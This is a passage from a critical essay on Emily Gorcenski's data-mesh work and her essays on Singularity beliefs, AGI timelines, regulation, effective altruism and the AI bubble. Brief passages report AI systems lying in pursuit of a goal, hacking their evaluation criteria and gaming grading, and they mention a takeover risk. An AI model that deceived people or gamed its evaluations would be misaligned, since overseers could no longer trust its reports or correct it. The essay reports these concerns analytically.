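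People who handle returns are not usually data engineers, so Dehghani's third principle is a self-service platform. The company provides storage, publishing tools and access controls that each team can use instead of building its own.

The fourth is shared governance built into software, which Dehghani calls federated computational governance. The business areas agree on a few common rules, and the platform enforces them automatically. If a rule lets only customer service see customers' names, the platform removes the names from the returns table before finance receives it, and no committee has to approve the request.

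### Why adoption stalls

Gorcenski and Dehghani discussed data mesh in practice on the Thoughtworks technology podcast, after Dehghani had left the company and published a book on the subject. Gorcenski said the biggest difficulty with every client was that they mistook data mesh for a new kind of platform. They asked how many copies of the data it would make, or how to get data out of it. After a long discussion, one client told her he now understood that he should have been asking how to get value out.

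She thought some of the old questions would disappear. When a client wanted to add a knowledge graph, a map of how a company's data are related, to a mesh she was demonstrating, she answered that the mesh already was one, because every data product specifies its inputs and outputs. That works well for tracing dependencies. If the forecast looks wrong, the retailer can see at once that it uses the returns table. But the connections don't show that finance counts a return when it pays the refund and the warehouse counts it when the parcel arrives. Somebody still has to write down the definitions and compare them.

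Gorcenski also warned against starting too small. She said any competent team should be able to build one data product, so a successful trial of one proves little. The difficulty is in building them repeatedly, with teams working independently under common rules, which means changing the company's infrastructure, software development and management at the same time. She understood why clients hesitated. Few could find enough people with data engineering skills for every business area, and many had data locked inside large commercial systems such as SAP that they were not going to remove.

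The returns team also needs a reason to do this work. The usual argument is that everyone gains once everyone takes part, but Gorcenski admitted this was "a hard sell at the beginning", when there is nothing yet to gain. She argued that a team can improve its own work by seeing how others use its data. For example, the returns team might learn from the forecasting team that one brand's coats always come back as too small, and put a warning on the product page. This is plausible where the team controls something it can improve. Otherwise, one department does the work while others get most of the benefit, so managers would have to reward that department in some other way.

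Critics object that data mesh often fails for these reasons, and that companies rarely have the budgets or the patience to reorganise themselves around their data. Much of this criticism now comes from Thoughtworks, where the idea began. The firm's *The state of data mesh in 2026*, published with a notice that the opinions are the authors' own, describes "a quiet graveyard of stalled projects". Data teams sit in IT departments that management treats as a cost, and they depend on short project budgets, while a data product needs money for as long as people use it. Some companies rename their old IT teams "domains" but give them no real authority. Others have spent a year planning perfect boundaries between business areas, or more than a year mapping their existing systems, before producing any new data product. Automating the rules is also difficult, because legal, compliance and business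 managers must first agree on them.

The article still recommends the approach. It reports that data products and self-service platforms have become standard, and advises companies to start with one urgent business problem and keep the first investment low. Gorcenski had put more emphasis on preparing the whole organisation from the outset. Starting small is easier to pay for, but the project could become the kind of isolated trial she warned about.

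Thoughtworks sells this work, and Gorcenski helped lead the practice that did it. Thoughtworks' *Data Mesh in practice*, a guide based on a project for the healthcare company Roche, also advertises the consultancy's methods, though it reports that some companies' projects never got past a proof of concept. A firm that sells help with organisational change has a reason to blame failures on too little of it. That explanation may well be right, but it can excuse almost any failure, and the 2026 article gives no count of the projects that succeeded or stalled. To her credit, Gorcenski told listeners that anyone who called the change easy was "trying to sell you something".

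Her advice about big data is a good test of whether a company needs data mesh. A retailer with five analysts in one room doesn't have the problem data mesh was designed to solve. It could get much of the benefit by asking the returns team to document one table and give notice before changing it.

### Leaving Thoughtworks

In *The Quarter Century*, an essay on her website, Gorcenski (2025) recalls spending five years helping to build a data team from almost nothing and rising to regional vice-president before a reorganisation in 2024 changed her position. She does not name the company, but calls it the one she moved to Germany to join. Her team's results were good, and she had hoped to propose improvements to the new management, but she writes that "nobody cared". Early in 2025 she was flying to sales planning meetings in Chicago, London and Bangalore. She resigned in person during an Nvidia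 conference, tired of an industry whose AI slogans she found empty.

On 31 December 2025, Gorcenski wrote that she had quickly found a new data science job based in the United States. She did not give her employer or title, and neither appears on the front page of her website, where she describes herself as a technologist, activist and writer based in Charlottesville. Profiles that still present her as head of data at Thoughtworks are out of date. The latest title given in a dated source is regional vice-president, the post she left in 2025.

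## Her essays on the metaverse, the Singularity and AI

While she was still selling data and AI services, Gorcenski published two essays about what she thought technology industry leaders hoped for. The first appeared on her website in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and the second in November 2023. Both concern the Singularity, a predicted point at which technology grows beyond human control or merges with human minds.

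### Zuckerberg's Basilisk

In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, was spending about $15 billion a year on the metaverse, a shared virtual world that people would enter mainly through headsets. In *Zuckerberg's Basilisk*, Gorcenski pointed out that the entire video meeting company Zoom was worth about $25 billion, and she saw no demand for meetings in virtual reality. She attributed the spending to a belief among some wealthy technologists that they would upload their minds to computers before they died and would need somewhere to live.

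She considered this belief "dorm room philosophy", but thought it mattered because the believers had money. So she assumed four hypotheses to see what would follow: that computers will one day hold human consciousness, that data and AI can reproduce it without a physical brain, that computing power will keep growing exponentially, and that enough consumers will adopt the metaverse for it to survive its early years.

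She then adapted Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted in 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. In it, a future superintelligent AI tortures digital copies of people who knew it might exist and did too little to bring it about, so anyone who hears of the threat now has a reason to help build the AI. But once the AI exists, torturing people cannot make it exist any sooner, so the threat works only if people today can predict that the AI would carry it out anyway. Gorcenski's short account leaves out this condition.

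Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, deleted the post. Labowe-Stoll writes in *The Deep Spiritual History of AI* that Yudkowsky feared the idea might be true. Yudkowsky later said he never thought Roko's argument was correct, but objected to spreading a type of idea that might harm readers and could not benefit them.

In Gorcenski's version, many algorithms, rather than a single AI, run the metaverse and build digital people from whatever data they have. They make a full copy of anyone who hands over a lifetime of messages and photographs. They also copy people who refuse, because Facebook can use friends' contact lists and other websites to assemble a "shadow profile" of a person who has never joined. These copies are poor, like background characters in a video game. Relatives could still visit one, but would find little of the person they knew.

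This change removes the gap in Roko's argument, which depends on someone carrying out a threat. A copy made from little data is poor without anyone deciding to punish its owner. But the change also weakens the religious comparison, because Gorcenski describes the sin as knowingly withholding data, and a person who had never heard of the metaverse would get an equally poor copy.

She did not present any of this as likely, and wrote that it need not worry people who don't believe in the Singularity or don't think a digital copy would be them. She also doubted that general AI was ever possible. But she thought convincing simulations of a personality might be coming, and at least one prominent believer in the Singularity is planning such a simulation. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the inventor Ray Kurzweil wants an AI to recreate his dead father from data, and expects the result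 to be more like his father than his father would be if he had lived.

Gorcenski was blunter on Twitter, where she wrote that rich technologists "need to believe they can build heaven". Harrison Dupré, in *Interesting Theory*, reported the thread sympathetically but admitted that it was "a bit of psychoanalysis". A year later, Gorcenski wrote that the metaverse had no other functional explanation. But a business motive would explain Meta's spending without any such belief. Meta's apps run on phones whose software Apple and Google control, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, had told colleagues in 2015 that he wanted a stronger position in whatever came after the phone.

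### Making God

Gorcenski's *Making God* is nearly 9,000 words long. She published it days after the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed and then reinstated the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

She starts with the historian David Noble, whose book *The Religion of Technology* describes how medieval Christianity went from seeing technology as irrelevant to salvation to seeing mastery over nature as God's will. She also draws on the historian David Nye's idea that Americans felt religious awe at Niagara Falls and then transferred it to railways, skyscrapers and rockets. She connects the two through manifest destiny, the nineteenth-century belief that God meant the United States to spread across the continent. Technology made that conquest possible, and the believers accepted its atrocities as a necessary part of God's work.

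Gorcenski writes that after the Second World War, the remaining question about human power over nature was whether people could create life. The US military paid for much of the early work on AI, and she lists the field's disappointments. A Pentagon programme on understanding speech had not met its goals after five years. In 1973 the Lighthill report, written for the British government, found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project failed about two decades later. She argues that believers responded to each failure by promising more, moving from artificial intelligence to artificial life and then to the Singularity, in which Kurzweil expected humans to merge with machines by the 2040s.

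Her history of AI leaves out the successes. She writes that by the 1990s AI research had met none of its stated goals, but during that decade neural networks began reading cheques for banks, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, a goal researchers had pursued since the 1950s.

The next part of the essay covers the revival of neural networks after 2012 and the alt-right's skill with social media, which she had seen firsthand. She then treats four fashions of the early 2020s as parts of one digital afterlife, in which the metaverse provides a place to live, cryptocurrency an economy, NFTs (tradable certificates for digital items) property, and generative AI the minds. The first three soon failed to win over the public. ChatGPT arrived less than three weeks after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, and people found it useful. Gorcenski offers no evidence that the makers of the four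 parts planned them together, although they fit together neatly. Investors moving from one fashion to the next would produce the same sequence.

A friend who had escaped an evangelical cult gave Gorcenski two tests for recognising one: whether members can ask forbidden questions without being ostracised, and whether the group falls apart without its leader. Gorcenski thought OpenAI failed the second, because most of its employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned. Many also had a financial reason to want him back, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt.

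She concludes that the AI movement has the marks of a millenarian cult, one that expects an imminent transformation of the world, and that it suits the American evangelical far right. She says she is not calling Altman or Kurzweil a Nazi. In her view, technologists think they are making a revolution while a political movement uses them.

Gorcenski credits the journalist Sigal Samuel with making the religious comparison some months earlier in far fewer words, and suggests that her own addition is the politics. Robert M. Geraci, a scholar of religion, had already found an apocalyptic theology in popular books on robots and AI, almost all by writers who rejected the God of Judaism and Christianity. Others have since made similar comparisons, including the humanist chaplain Epstein in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*.

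Two blogs briefly praised the essay but did not test its argument. Bjarnason (2023), in *Making God by Emily F. Gorcenski*, recommended it as a fairly detailed history of "the singularity cult that dominates tech today", and (Roughly) Daily called it substantial and important.

Gorcenski still saw value in her own trade. She wrote that she had earned a few million dollars from data work over her career and that many businesses had found good value in recommendation engines and forecasts. She also wrote that data science had "good, even humanitarian applications", but she did not count making a god among them.

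### Religious ancestry and truth

Even if hopes and fears about AI descend from Christianity, their origin doesn't show whether they are justified. According to Labowe-Stoll's history, George Boole believed that his algebra would reveal the mind of God, and computers now run on that algebra whatever their users believe. Similarities between Christian and AI apocalypses therefore don't support the conclusion, in an essay from the Social Science Research Council, that warnings of an AI apocalypse matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

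Where a belief came from can show why people might want it to be true, which is a good reason to check their evidence carefully. Gorcenski's better argument is about how believers behaved when their predictions failed, because people who promise more after every failure are not learning from evidence.

But some predictions have since come true. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Aaronson discusses Yudkowsky's early warnings and notes that AI systems have already lied to people in pursuit of a goal and hacked the criteria used to evaluate them. He also calls these systems' abilities the greatest scientific surprise of his lifetime, so he, at least, had not expected them as an article of faith.

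None of this makes it more likely that people will live forever inside computers. Gorcenski treats mind uploading, human-level AI and the danger of losing control of AI as parts of a single belief system, but someone can think mind uploading is nonsense and still accept the other two.

### How close AGI was

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Gorcenski wrote in November 2023 that "we are not close" to it, but she gave no timeline.

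Three years later, AI could do much more. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared in November 2026. Mathematicians had been looking for one since 1859. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these tools closely, writes that coding agents became reliable enough for software engineers' daily work in November 2025, and that there was another jump, in making computer games, in October 2026.

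The systems still had odd weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The five best got at least 96% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly every time a question was repeated or slightly reworded.

Predicted timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI) had also become short. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal in October. Both men have a commercial interest in AI, so their forecasts call for more caution than a mathematical proof, which anyone with the training can check.

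If Gorcenski meant that AGI would not arrive within a year or two, she was right. But she used the claim to argue that companies would give up almost nothing by promising not to build a dangerous superintelligence, and for that argument, four or five years is a short wait. The long record of failure misled her, because most of it came from other methods running on far weaker computers. She had described this change herself when she wrote about how graphics processors revived neural networks.

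### Extinction, present harms and regulation

Gorcenski accused Singularity theorists of warning regulators that a superintelligence might destroy humanity, and supporting rules against creating one, while also promoting the technology as imminent. She thought this drew attention away from unemployment, misinformation and software with social injustice built in. She called it regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

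Some of the people giving the warnings don't fit this description. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Forbes Australia reported that in November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it. At the same event, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores and that they are learning to game the grading. Gorcenski's invented vote-counting code, which passed its tests, was a simpler version of this problem.

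Dario Amodei is a better test of her charge, because he runs the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI labs and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

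A government that can stop a training run places a real burden on the company doing the training, and Gorcenski did not expect such companies to accept that. But expensive rules can also favour the leading companies. Anthropic could pay for evaluators more easily than a newcomer, and a compulsory wait might hold back a rival trying to overtake it. The effect would depend largely on which developers the law covered.

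Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues that restrictions should be narrow and address specific, measurable risks, not hypothetical ones. This position resembles the engineering rules Gorcenski once proposed for voting machines. But the first danger it lists is catastrophic misuse, including cyberattacks, so a measurable risk need not be one of the social harms that concern her.

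*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments, with 10,800 participants, that test her claim about distraction more directly. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

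That is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislators, the people Gorcenski was writing about, who have limited time and hear from lobbyists for years. Her own evidence is also mixed. She mentions that Google fired the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, but that was in 2020, after a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models. Extinction became a regular subject for regulators well after that, so Google didn't need it as a distraction to push her out.

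### Effective altruism, longtermism and fascism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Gorcenski summarises it as the belief that giving is good, that people must earn more to give more, and that this justifies enormous profits, even fraudulent ones. She had in mind Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and a prominent effective altruist, whom a jury had convicted of fraud three weeks earlier.

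The first part of the summary describes "earning to give", a real recommendation that the philosopher William MacAskill had urged Bankman-Fried, then a student, to follow. The movement's main authors rejected the part about fraud. In *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before FTX collapsed, MacAskill wrote that calculations that justify harm by its good consequences are almost never correct in practice. After the collapse, he wrote that anyone who had committed fraud had abandoned the movement's principles.

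Gorcenski's criticism is still reasonable, because such warnings don't help much if nobody acts on them. Time reported in 2023 that people had warned leading effective altruists about Bankman-Fried's conduct years before. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it, and he was willing to keep taking it. Each bet raises the expected total by 2%, but after ten bets the chance that anything is left is about 0.12%. A person can reason like this without approving of fraud, but he has little reason to stop while the next gamble still looks favourable.

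Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Gorcenski objects that it makes any present injustice look trivial beside the interests of people not yet born. Some longtermist writing supports her objection. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, the philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country may do more for the long-run future than saving one in a poor country.

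That can lead to ugly priorities, but it isn't fascism. Gorcenski herself treats the promised rebirth of a national ideal as a defining feature of fascism, but longtermists generally give people equal weight regardless of their country or date of birth. She relies instead on a shared story in which the believers are both the victims of a threat and the only people who can defeat it. Many movements have told such a story, including some that fought fascism.

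Her main example, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, partly supports her argument and partly undercuts it. She was right that his "techno-optimist" manifesto of October 2023 drew on fascist and neoreactionary ideas. Its list of "patron saints" includes Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who co-wrote the Italian fascists' manifesto of 1919. But Andreessen also attacks the idea of "existential risk", the longtermists' central concern, along with tech ethics and social responsibility.

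Her warning about the industry and the far right has held up better than the intellectual lineage she traced. The Nation's *Tech Fascism Has Come for American Democracy* (2026) and Hayes, in *Silicon Valley’s Billionaire Cults Are Coming for Democracy*, both describe technology billionaires seeking political power, and Hayes says that the investor Peter Thiel and others are expressing anti-democratic ideas in Christian language. Both are interviews with the same journalist, Gil Durán, so they count as one view. Thiel's 2025 lectures fit that view well, but in them he treated people who want to stop AI as the enemy and named Yudkowsky as the kind of person who might serve the Antichrist.

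### The bubble

Gorcenski expected the generative AI bubble to burst, correcting herself mid-sentence from "if" to "when". She compared it to the metaverse. The consultancy McKinsey had estimated that the metaverse could be worth up to $5 trillion by 2030, and later gave similar figures for generative AI.

By the end of 2026 the AI bubble had not burst, and the comparison with the metaverse no longer held. According to Storm's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. But it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received. In December, Fortune reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had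 been roughly flat at about $50 billion for two months.

Many people still expect a crash. Storm, an economist, thinks it will be expensive for society as well as for investors. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) accepts that language models have value, but predicts a collapse unless they bring huge gains in productivity. The Nation's podcast *A Practical Guide to Messing With Big Tech Oligarchs* (2026), with the writer Cory Doctorow, presents AI as the biggest financial scam in history. Marcus has made the economic case for expecting a crash since August 2023, but conceded in *Is this the moment when the Generative AI bubble finally deflates?* that enthusiasm only rose for most of that time.

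Her prediction of a crash has no date, so it can always come true later, and the losses make it reasonable. But a crash would not prove the rest of her essay right. Railway shares collapsed in the 1840s and internet shares in 2000, and people kept using railways and the internet.

Gorcenski has treated generative AI as an ordinary business tool. Her website lists two undated pieces on it, one on reducing information security risks and one briefing business leaders. The page for the briefing, Thoughtworks' *Drive impact, not hype*, advertises "immense potential" and "huge opportunities". Her December 2025 essay about resigning was much less enthusiastic.
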